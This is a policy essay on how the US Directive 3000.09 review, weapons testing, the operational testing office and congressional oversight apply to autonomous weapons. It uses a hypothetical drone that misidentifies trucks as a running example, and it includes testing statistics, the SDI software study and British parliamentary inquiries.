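A good test would reveal the drone's errors on trucks even if the manufacturer didn't mention them. Directive 3000.09 requires testing for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. For some weapons, it also requires senior officials to examine the evidence before development and again before the armed forces use the weapon. What those officials learn depends on who ran the tests and whether the service submits the weapon for their review.

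### Which weapons need senior review

The directive leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any software that isn't itself a weapon system. The last exclusion matters more as armed forces use AI to plan attacks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Such software can influence what people decide to strike, but it doesn't have to go through senior review unless the Pentagon adopts a proposal like CSIS's to treat it as a weapon.

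Four kinds of weapon are within the directive but exempt from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people.
3. Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, on the same two conditions.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

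The drone finds and attacks armoured vehicles by itself, so none of these exemptions applies. Adding a mode in which an operator picks each vehicle wouldn't exempt it, because a weapon with both modes still needs approval. A version sold without the autonomous mode would be exempt. The Department of Defense makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies such a weapon to attack autonomously without approval.

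To start the process, the service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service asks. Acquisition rules are supposed to require the service to record why a weapon falls under one of the four exemptions. The directive doesn't require a similar record when a service decides that a retrained model doesn't "substantially differ" from the approved one, so an auditor might find no record of why the drone's new software wasn't reviewed.

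### Who approves, and who advises them

Three officials have to approve the weapon at each stage, so any one of them can block it.

| Official | Civilian or military | Approves before | Main sources of technical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Civilian | Development and fielding | The policy office that receives requests; the working group |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Civilian | Development | Staff who oversee developmental testing; the CDAO |
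| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Civilian | Fielding | Acquisition staff; the working group |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Serving officer | Development and fielding | The Joint Staff; the working group |
| Deputy secretary | Civilian | Neither, but can waive both reviews | Whoever asks for the waiver; the deputy's own staff |

Civilians outnumber the officer two to one at both stages. These officials rely heavily on the working group, which includes people from the under secretaries' offices, the general counsel, the CDAO, the operational testing office and four parts of the Joint Staff. Its members must be government employees or serving members of the armed forces, so the manufacturer's staff cannot join. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023, told Breaking Defense that the group gathers the information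 senior leaders need, "to essentially put the paper package together". The group can therefore decide whether a finding such as the drone's error rate on trucks appears on the first page or in an annex.

The under secretary for research oversees developmental testing but approves a weapon only before development, when there are test plans and few results. By the time the results exist, the acquisition under secretary has taken over approval. Research staff remain in the working group, so their knowledge is still available, but their under secretary can no longer refuse the weapon.

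### What the approvers have to verify

Before development, the approvers verify, among other things, that the weapon is designed to stay within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop or ask the operator if it can't. They also verify that its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. This is the only explicit check on those risks in either list, and it happens before anyone has measured how the finished weapon behaves.

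Before a weapon is fielded, the officials who approve it are supposed to see evidence of what it can do. For the drone, most of that evidence would come from the military service and the manufacturer.

| What approvers verify before fielding | Likely source of the evidence | What a civilian expert would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests assessed performance under realistic conditions | Service testers | Raw results and the reasons for choosing each scenario |
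| Unintended behaviour can be corrected quickly | Manufacturer | The code and training data, or a live demonstration |
| Someone is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use | The service | Records from units that use the drone |
| Operators understand the weapon and can switch it off | Service trainers and testers | A chance to watch ordinary operators |
| The weapon has passed a legal review | Service lawyers and the general counsel | The same test results the lawyers relied on |

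Civilian approval is weakest when only one party can do the technical work. If only the manufacturer can retrain a drone, the approvers have to rely on the manufacturer's own demonstration to judge how quickly the drone can be corrected. They may also lack the test data, since the manufacturer can own it. The legal review has a similar weakness, because lawyers can't learn a drone's error rate from the law of war. A lawyer who believes that the drone mistakes 2 trucks in 100 for armoured vehicles might reach a different conclusion if the number were 10.

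The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and leaves the approvers to decide what is acceptable. Civilian leaders can reasonably make that decision, provided the package they receive shows the drone's errors on trucks as well as its overall accuracy.

### Waivers, and a record nobody can see

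In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four approvers can ask the deputy secretary to waive both reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among the directive's significant loopholes. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers, though Congress now has to be told about them. A waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate section on testing, so on paper even an urgently needed drone must go through rigorous trials.

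The Pentagon says little about its reviews, so it is very hard to tell how well they work. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a spokesperson said that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through senior review since the policy began in 2012. Either no weapon had qualified or those that did had received waivers. In 2023 Horowitz declined to comment on particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as mostly unwilling to discuss the subject.

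Even if the record showed no reviews, the policy could still have influenced weapons that no under secretary saw. The services may have kept an operator in the decision partly to avoid the review. They may also have misclassified weapons. An outsider can't distinguish between these explanations without knowing which weapons the services considered submitting.

### Is the 2023 text still in force?

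The January 2023 version of the directive appears to be the current one. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Trump also ordered a review every year, which CSIS notes is the policy's first fixed revision cycle.

The directive is department policy, so the officials it constrains can rewrite it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June, warning that a rapid update might compress testing or limit the human judgment of commanders and operators. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Senators Coons and Reed (2026), would put review and verification requirements into law, so that a defence secretary could not remove them alone.

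Some of the directive's requirements have changed in practice without any edit to its text. Approvers must verify that a weapon's AI is consistent with the department's Responsible AI plan, but in January Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI". The directive also relies on the testing office to decide what data to collect and how to retest modified weapons. Hegseth had cut that office's civilian staff by more than half the year before.

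### How testing produces the evidence

Weapons normally go through two kinds of testing. Developmental tests check whether the weapon meets its technical requirements, often while engineers are still changing it. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions that resemble combat. The directive requires both, even for weapons bought through the Pentagon's fast-track programmes.

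Testers first choose scenarios, which for the drone should include dusk, dust, camouflaged vehicles, decoys and enough civilian traffic to show how it responds to trucks. An enemy who has seen the drone will also try to fool it, so the directive calls for trials against adversaries who adapt. Testers should include scenarios that nobody expects the drone to meet, because a service that leaves out trucks when it expects none in the area won't learn how the drone responds to them.

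Next they need test data, meaning images or live vehicles with known identities. If the manufacturer trained the model on the same images, a high score may show only that the model fits those images. Near-duplicates cause the same problem. Consecutive frames from one video look like many tests but show the same truck from almost the same angle.

Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Suppose they fly 50 missions with four trucks in each, and on four of these missions the drone selects one truck as a target. The testers could report this in three ways:

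- 4 errors in 200 trucks, or 2%.
- 4 bad missions in 50, or 8%.
- 1 wrong strike in 200 trucks, or 0.5%, if the operator stopped the other three attacks in time.

All three figures are accurate. The last one measures the drone and its operator together, which is useful if an operator will always be watching but misleading if the drone will later fly beyond radio range. A service that wants the drone has an obvious reason to prefer the most favourable figure, so somebody should decide which one to use before the trials begin.

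Operational trials then show how people use the weapon and how it performs in field conditions. Operators may launch it too early or ignore its warnings, and a camera may fail when dust gets into it. These trials are expensive, especially if each attack destroys a drone. Testers can save money by flying the drone unarmed and recording what it would have attacked, or by using simulations. The directive encourages automated tools "whenever feasible", but a simulation includes only the difficulties its designers built into it.

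After the manufacturer changes the drone, the service has to test it again. The directive's wording on this fits older software better than trained models. It directs testers to look for new "operating states", such as a new search or attack mode, and to test how the weapon behaves in them. Retraining changes how the drone recognises armour but adds no modes. The directive separately requires testing after any change to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", so the retrained drone needs new trials. Whether these include trucks depends on whether someone counts telling trucks from armour as a critical safety feature.

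### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose the drone meets 300 civilian trucks in testing and attacks none of them. The service might conclude that it doesn't attack trucks. A drone with a failure rate of 1%, however, would pass all 300 trials with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. Higher failure rates would make a clean run even less likely. Testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no more than about 1%. For other numbers of trials, they find the highest plausible rate *p* by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of trials. A handy approximation is 3 divided by *n*.

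| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Wrong attacks if drones meet 10,000 trucks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit in each row, or even zero. But an official who wants assurance of fewer than ten wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters needs about 3,000 trials without a wrong attack. Few programmes could afford to fly that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from recorded images or simulation.

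The calculation holds only if the 300 trials are independent and resemble the drone's future use. If the testers filmed 30 trucks ten times each, and the drone always reacts to the same truck in the same way, they have 30 trials' worth of evidence and the limit is 9.5%. Missions without a truck also shouldn't count as trials. A service might fly 300 missions without an error, of which only ten involved a truck. A drone that mistakes one truck in ten for armour would make no mistakes on those ten about 35% of the time.

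A change of region can weaken the conclusion further. Suppose flatbeds make up a tenth of the trucks in the new region and the 300 trials included none. The trials put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for other trucks but no bound on the rate for flatbeds. The overall rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. Nobody seriously expects the drone to attack every flatbed, but that is an engineering judgment that no trial has tested.

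Retraining has a similar effect, since the 300 trials measured a model that the service no longer uses. The trials still have some value, because the new model may behave much like the old one. Testers can run both versions on, for example, 10,000 stored images and examine the ones where the answers differ. If 100 differ and most show trucks that the new version labels as armour, testers can spot the fault in an afternoon. If only a few differ, the old trials remain a fair guide for conditions like those in the images. This comparison takes little work, and any approver could ask for it, but it can't reveal errors on kinds of truck that are missing from the stored images.

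### An independent office for operational testing

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The president appoints a civilian to the post with the Senate's consent, and the director does not work for any of the services. The services' own test organisations run most operational trials. The director's office approves the test plans for major weapons and any others on its oversight list, evaluates the results and reports on them to Congress every year.

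Under Directive 3000.09, the office also evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have been tested rigorously enough. It has a member in the working group but doesn't approve weapons itself. If the drone is on the oversight list, that member can tell the approvers that the trials included too few trucks. If it isn't, the service still has to test the drone, but the office may not have seen any of the results.

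On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its workforce and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes his argument that these functions did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Of the 126 posts, 106 had been filled.

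GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, breaks down most of the posts.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
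| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because they omit two directorates that the office closed, one of which covered emerging technologies, among other things. Space and cyber had recovered fairly well by January. Land warfare, the area most likely to handle a drone that hunts armoured vehicles, had five posts, down from 19.

### What the cuts changed

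The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The cuts don't explain all of the drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee others. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six in June 2025, then fell to about four by January. These ratios are rough, because they count administrative posts and leave out military staff.

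The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they were covering more programmes than before, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They reported a particular gap in electronic warfare. For the drone, an assessor from the wrong field might see that the service had run 300 trials and not ask how many involved trucks. The office has kept its legal powers, but in terms of the principal-agent model, its staff are now less likely to examine a programme's testing closely and less likely to recognise problems when they do.

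A halt in work on a support contract also disrupted the testing office's staff's access to test data for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the data. Cuts to secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified weapons. The office's deputy directors used to be senior executives, with roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. Defense News reports that more junior staff now do those jobs alongside their own, though the director is trying to upgrade the posts.

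Nobody has yet shown that a faulty weapon reached troops because of the cuts. GAO's evidence of harm comes mainly from the remaining staff, who had watched most of their colleagues leave and had reason to think the work was important, but the staffing numbers and the two-month interruption don't depend on anyone's opinion. Faults that the office would have caught in 2025 may not appear until the weapons see heavy use, and when testing misses a fault, there is usually no record of who should have found it. The Pentagon was still analysing the office's workload in June 2026.

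Fast-track programmes may leave a bigger gap in the oversight of autonomous weapons. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets services prototype and field equipment without some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Its staff worry that services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Drones suit the fast-track route because they are relatively cheap and change quickly.

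### Who should run the tests

The manufacturer can test earliest and most often, and its engineers know which images they trained the model on. Their tests are essential for finding faults while they are easy to fix, but are weaker evidence that no faults remain, even when nobody cheats. Suppose the manufacturer trains 14 versions of the drone's software, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and runs 300 independent trials on each. There is about an even chance that at least one version passes without a failure. If the official hears only about that version, its clean record will look like strong evidence of safety when it was mostly luck, so the official should ask how many versions failed.

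The service knows the terrain and the operators, and its trials can show what happens when a tired crew uses the drone at dusk, but it also wants the weapon. Under a recent policy, described in the U.S. Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, the executives who deliver equipment also decide when it is ready for release to soldiers. The Army says its safety standards stay the same. Giving one person both jobs should shorten arguments about readiness, but senior officials may learn of some safety problems through those arguments.

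An independent office has no stake in a programme's success. It can compare drones from different services and insist on scenarios that both the manufacturer and the service would rather skip. But it has few staff, sees the drone later, knows less about how crews use it, and depends on other people's data. Its staff may also ask for more tests than the risk justifies, because they are blamed for missed faults but not for delays. Independence also doesn't help when neither the office nor the service knows how the drone behaves in a new region.

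The three can divide the work. The manufacturer could run thousands of tests on recorded images, and the service could run the live trials. The independent office could keep a set of images that neither has seen and choose some of the scenarios. For the drone, adding 1,000 trucks from the new region to the hidden set would probably help the official more than another 300 missions over empty desert. The office would need only a few people for this, but at least one would have to understand image recognition.

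### Does testing cost more than it saves?

Hegseth argues for speed because of the risk of having no weapon. The Brennan Center records that he has called the purchase of new weapons "unacceptably slow", and in November 2025 he told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A defence that is still being tested does not help a unit that is under drone attack now. If testing is slow, the enemy may also have stopped using the camouflage a model was tested against by the time the model is certified.

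The argument for faster review is strong for defensive weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a memo in November 2026 to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons. Directive 3000.09 already exempts an operator-supervised weapon from senior review if it defends a staffed base against a sudden drone attack. The argument is weaker for a drone that searches for vehicles on roads civilians use. Soldiers bear much of the risk of waiting for that drone, but civilian drivers bear most of the risk of skipping its tests and have no say in the decision.

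More thorough testing doesn't have to mean more delay. Much of a test programme's time can go on waiting for a range, arranging access to data or repeating trials that another service has already run, none of which reveals much about the weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the Pentagon considers modern testing crucial to getting weapons to troops faster, and the report's subtitle calls for updated policies to support such testing. That suggests changing how the tests work rather than removing them.

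The US government has ordered work on several parts of a system for testing military AI. The White House memorandum of June 2026 told officials to plan an AI test range for national security uses, if funding is available. It also gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The defence secretary contributes through the director of the National Security Agency, who is normally a serving officer, so a civilian approver may use methods that a military-led agency helped to write. Congress has separately required a standard framework for assessing AI models the Defence Department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. GAO has asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test data.

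For the drone, a government-owned set of labelled images could cut a three-month review to a few days. Software would automatically test every update on the images and list errors separately for tanks, flatbeds and other trucks. An update could go ahead after a short live trial if the error rate on trucks stayed within the approvers' limit, but would go back to the manufacturer if the rate rose from 2% to 10%.

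Someone would have to keep adding images from new regions, because a fixed set becomes a poor guide to how the drone will perform in the next war. The office would also have to limit what it tells the manufacturer, because a company that receives a detailed score after every attempt can gradually adjust its model to the hidden images, and its score will then improve faster than the drone's actual performance.

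## What legislatures can check for themselves

Congress can refuse to pay for the retrained drone, but it can't test one. The manufacturer, the service and the Pentagon's testers hold the trial results, the strike records and the software, and much of this is secret. Members of Congress may see secret material because they hold office, but they can't show it to a university statistician, and their staff need security clearances to help them with it. Most of what a legislature knows about a weapon therefore comes from the executive branch, which is also asking for the money to buy it.

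### How Congress finds things out

| Tool | What it could reveal about the drone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Its price, the number ordered and any sudden growth | The Pentagon writes the budget documents, which don't list errors |
| Hearings | An official's answer, in public and on the record | The official may answer a different question |
| Required reports | The same facts every year, in a standard form | The department reports on itself |
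| Audits | Original records, read by outsiders | They are slow and cover few programmes |
| Classified briefings | Details too sensitive to publish | Members can't discuss them openly or consult an uncleared expert |

The budget gives Congress the most leverage, and Congress also withholds small sums to get information. One section of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's version of the next annual defence bill, would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until the secretary gives a briefing on a laboratory project. Another would withhold funds until the Pentagon reports on how it buys software.

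Congress can also block a decision that the military and the president both want. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly, 2024), an Air Force officer's thesis, describes how Congress stopped the Air Force and the Obama administration from retiring the A-10 attack aircraft. Harnly tests the common view that an agent with two principals gains freedom by playing one off against the other, and concludes that disagreement between Congress and the president doesn't reliably give the military more freedom. Two of the three cases were chosen because they looked like exceptions, so they can't show how often this happens. The A-10 had also been flying for decades, and members of Congress could judge it without test data. That would be much harder with a drone whose main fault appears only in a table of errors.

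Hearings work less well on technical questions. In the May 2026 exchange that The Cipher Brief published, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael whether the Pentagon had formally reviewed the rules on autonomous weapons. He said the rules needed updating, but not whether they had been reviewed. The session lasted 85 minutes and also covered laser weapons, chip sales to China and the dispute with Anthropic, which left little time to press him.

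### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to monitor the executive. In a "police patrol", the legislature inspects a sample of government activity on its own initiative, looking for problems. In a "fire alarm" system, it gives other people an easy way to complain and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to prefer fire alarms, because members waste less time on programmes that nobody objects to and get credit for helping the people who complain.

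Fire alarms have worked in defence. After the invasion of Grenada, special operators went to congressional staff and helped bring about a new command. But the drone's errors on trucks might not set one off. The drivers live abroad and may never learn what hit them. A single unit sees too few strikes to notice the pattern, and the manufacturer's engineers could lose their jobs by speaking up. Congress is more likely to hear from a company that lost the contract or a town that lost a factory, and neither would know about the errors.

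That makes patrols more important for secret software. They cost more because someone who can recognise a fault has to inspect the software even when nothing is wrong.

### Parnas and the missile-defence software

Congress once had its own experts examine the software planned for President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (nicknamed Star Wars), which was meant to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. The software would have had to track thousands of warheads and decoys and assign weapons to them within minutes.

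In 1985 the Pentagon set up a panel to advise on the computing. One member, David Parnas, was a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada who had long advised the US Navy. He resigned that June and explained why in eight short papers. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Software can be in far more states than anyone can test, and a tiny change in its input can change its behaviour completely.
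2. Large programs become reliable only after people have used them, found the faults and repaired them.
3. Nobody could rehearse a full Soviet attack, and the Soviet Union would choose the decoys and tactics.
4. So nobody could justifiably trust the software before the one occasion on which it had to work.

Parnas claimed only that engineers could never know that what they built was good enough. The rest of the panel agreed that software was a hard limit on the project, but thought the task could be manageable if engineers designed the whole defence around the software instead of adding it at the end.

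His reasoning partly applies to the drone, since an enemy also chooses its camouflage and testers can't try every view of every truck. But the drone will make many attacks, so its makers can learn from the early ones, whereas a missile defence would have had only one chance.

### What Congress's own experts did

Parnas had in effect alerted Congress to a problem, and Congress had an agency that could investigate it. The Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, advised Congress on science and technology under a board with equal numbers from each party. In December 1985 Congress ordered the office to study the feasibility of missile defence, including the software. The timing suggests that Parnas's resignation had some influence, though he wasn't the only critic.

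The office's staff wrote the study with help from contractors and an outside advisory panel. The staff included David Weiss, a software engineer who had worked with Parnas at the Naval Research Laboratory. Congress therefore had someone who could follow the argument in detail, although a supporter of the programme might have doubted that he was neutral.

The Office of Technology Assessment's staff could use classified information but couldn't publish all of it. In the public version of its *SDI* (1988), the three chapters on countermeasures and on surviving an attack are little more than placeholders. An online copy lists each at about 6 kilobytes, compared with 282 for the chapter on software. Members of Congress could read the classified chapters, but outside scientists couldn't check them.

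The study's best-known finding was that the defence might "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a war. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* overstated this, reporting that it "likely would". The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected the criticism of the software but reported the finding more accurately, as a "significant probability". A one-in-five chance of catastrophic failure, for example, could be significant without being likely. The study also supported much of the research.

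In the spring of 1988 Congress could compare two accounts of the Strategic Defense Initiative. The *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) came from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the programme, and had about nine pages on the system for managing a battle. The Office of Technology Assessment's account had whole chapters on battle management, computing and software.

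The study's effect is hard to judge. Opponents of the programme cited it, and Congress gave Reagan less money than he asked for, but Congress had done the same in every earlier year of the programme. The United States never built the full system, so nobody found out whether the software would have failed. The study's clearest benefit was that members of Congress no longer had to choose between Parnas's word and the Pentagon's.

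In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost about $20 million a year, and it closed that September. Critics said it was slow and duplicated other agencies' work. The complaint about speed was fair. The public version of the missile-defence study appeared 29 months after Congress ordered it. A manufacturer that retrained a drone every three months would have produced nine new versions in that time.

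Congress still has the Congressional Research Service and GAO, which set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. GAO now comes closest to actively looking for problems in military AI, but its two-year review of the CDAO relied partly on self-reports from military components. An office like the old one could have examined the drone's images instead, if the Pentagon had allowed it.

### What the Pentagon must report about autonomous weapons

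Each of the last three annual defence acts has added a reporting requirement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* sets out.

| Act | What sets it off | What the defence committees get | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | A change to Directive 3000.09 | A briefing on the change and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Nothing; it recurs every year | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | 31 December, from 2025 to 2029 |
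| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | A waiver of senior review | Written notice of the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | 30 days after the waiver |

The annual report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received waivers and those still under review, according to DefenseScoop (2024). It must also date the approvals and waivers. The report could finally show whether any weapon has gone through senior review. But the defence secretary decides which periods the first report should cover, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. Any report may also have a classified annex, so the public could learn very little of what the committees learn.

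The waiver rule is the most durable of these laws. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §130g*, it is now a permanent part of the US Code and covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by renaming the policy. The notice must be unclassified, though some details can go in an annex.

Congress still might not learn that a waiver has lasted longer than expected. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send an update. Suppose the deputy secretary waived the drone's review in March 2026 for six months, and the waiver was still in force two years later. Congress would have had a notice in April 2026 and an entry in that December's report. Later reports cover only the time since the previous report, so they might not mention the waiver.

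The retrained drone could fall outside these laws. If the service decides that the new software doesn't "substantially differ" from the old, there is no approval, waiver or review to report. The list also depends on which weapons the services call autonomous, and Just Security argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous" means. Even a complete list would give the committees the date of the drone's approval but not its error rate on trucks.

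Another part of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means at least 500 users a year. A drone flown by a few small units could have too few users to qualify, no matter how dangerous its mistakes are.

### What the 2027 bills would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would go much further. According to Liang, it would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For the drone, that repository could give an auditor one place to look for errors from every unit.

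The bill would put the review process into law and make the operational testing office responsible for ensuring these weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision intended to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The bill doesn't directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still use them to skip a review required by law.

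The House bill is less detailed on autonomous weapons and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. But it would cover some software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force.

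Both bills stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. A Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Eight days later the House passed its version by 216 to 212. Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran, and House Republicans had arranged to attach a disputed voting law (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous weapons in late October (Price, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, 2026). Putting these rules in the annual defence bill gives them a good chance of passing eventually, but it also means that party disputes over unrelated issues can delay them.

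### Reports that AI drafts

Congress required about 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO counts cited in Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. The Pentagon now uses AI to write some of its reports to Congress. Michael said in June 2026 that he could load the relevant papers into an AI tool and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take staff 200 hours.

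If each of the 1,400 reports took 200 hours, they would occupy about 150 people for a year. At five hours each, four people could do the work in that time. The real saving in hours must be smaller because many reports are short, but it could still be large. Congress would benefit if reports arrived on time and the staff used the saved hours to collect better information.

Faster drafting doesn't improve the papers that go into the tool, though. If those papers include the summary page giving the drone's 97% accuracy but leave out the full trial results, the AI will produce a well-written report that doesn't mention trucks. An official who spent weeks on the same report might have phoned the testers and learned about the trucks, or might have just copied the summary page.

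There is very little evidence that the new reports are good. Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon science official, said that a short-staffed team had used AI to produce its best report in five years. That was the team's opinion of its own work, and he did not identify the report. A better test would be to give auditors some reports drafted by AI and some by staff, along with the original records, and have them count the errors and omissions in each.

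Congress also has to read what it receives. Reading 1,400 reports at three hours each would take more than two people a full year, not counting time to check the figures. Congressional staff could use AI for this too. It could compare this year's report on the drone with last year's and point out that a table of errors had disappeared, but it couldn't find a table that the Pentagon had never sent.

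A required report is a form of routine oversight in which the department inspects itself. Producing it faster may help Congress get an answer, but checking that answer still requires access to the records and someone who understands them. The Senate bill would repeal some existing reporting requirements, which could help if it gives staff more time for the reports that matter. It would also repeal a requirement for GAO to review missile-defence programmes, which would mean giving up an outside check.

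### Two British inquiries

Britain's Parliament relies more on inquiries by its select committees, which can call witnesses and ask for papers. The government normally replies to their recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. Parliament also has a small science office, founded in 1989, which mostly writes short briefings.

In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee examining AI in weapons said the government should adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon and give Parliament enough information to scrutinise its policy. The committee accepted that some details were sensitive but warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. It also doubted that the Ministry of Defence had the expertise to buy AI well.

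In its 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition, partly because countries had not agreed on one. It also repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Parliament can't easily check that assurance without knowing what the government counts as fully autonomous.

The House of Commons Defence Committee was more worried that the armed forces were adopting AI too slowly. *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) found a gap between the ministry's ambitions and its actions, and called for more people with digital skills. The government was more receptive to this than it had been to the Lords' request for a definition, and was already preparing a wider defence review. More specialists would help the ministry question its suppliers, but they would work for ministers rather than Parliament.

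Both inquiries dealt with policy and didn't test a particular weapon. If Britain bought the retrained drone, a committee could ask the defence secretary how often the drone mistook trucks for armoured vehicles. If the defence secretary declined to answer on security grounds, the committee could publish the refusal, but it would have no test results of its own.

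## Experts who move between the forces, government and industry

An overseer with no engineers can hire some, but the people who know a military AI system best have usually worked for the company or service that made it. The official who has to approve the retrained drone might recruit one of the manufacturer's twenty engineers, then lose that engineer to a rival company two years later. During those two years, a staff list would show the engineer as a civilian official, but not whether they still owned the manufacturer's shares or hoped to go back.

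Real careers are just as hard to classify. Fortune (2024) reports that Michael Kratsios went from the investment firm Thiel Capital to being US chief technology officer, then joined the AI company Scale AI in 2021 and President Trump's transition team in 2024. He is now the country's science and technology adviser, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Owen West, who is helping to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command, is a Marine Corps veteran who traded energy at Goldman Sachs before running the Defense Innovation Unit, as Vincent notes.

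### Officials who join contractors

The best figures on this movement come from GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021). GAO used tax and company records to find out which people who left the Defense Department from 2014 to 2019 were working for one of 14 large contractors in 2019.

| People who left the department, 2014–2019 | Number | Working for the 14 contractors in 2019 | Share |
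|---|---|---|---|
| Senior and acquisition officials | 100,660 | 1,718 | 1.7% |
| Everyone else | 1,397,222 | 35,314 | 2.5% |

"Senior" here means generals, admirals and top civilian executives. Acquisition officials are middle-ranking officers and civilians in jobs such as managing programmes or awarding contracts. The drone's programme manager would count as an acquisition official, but a sergeant who flew it would be in the second row.

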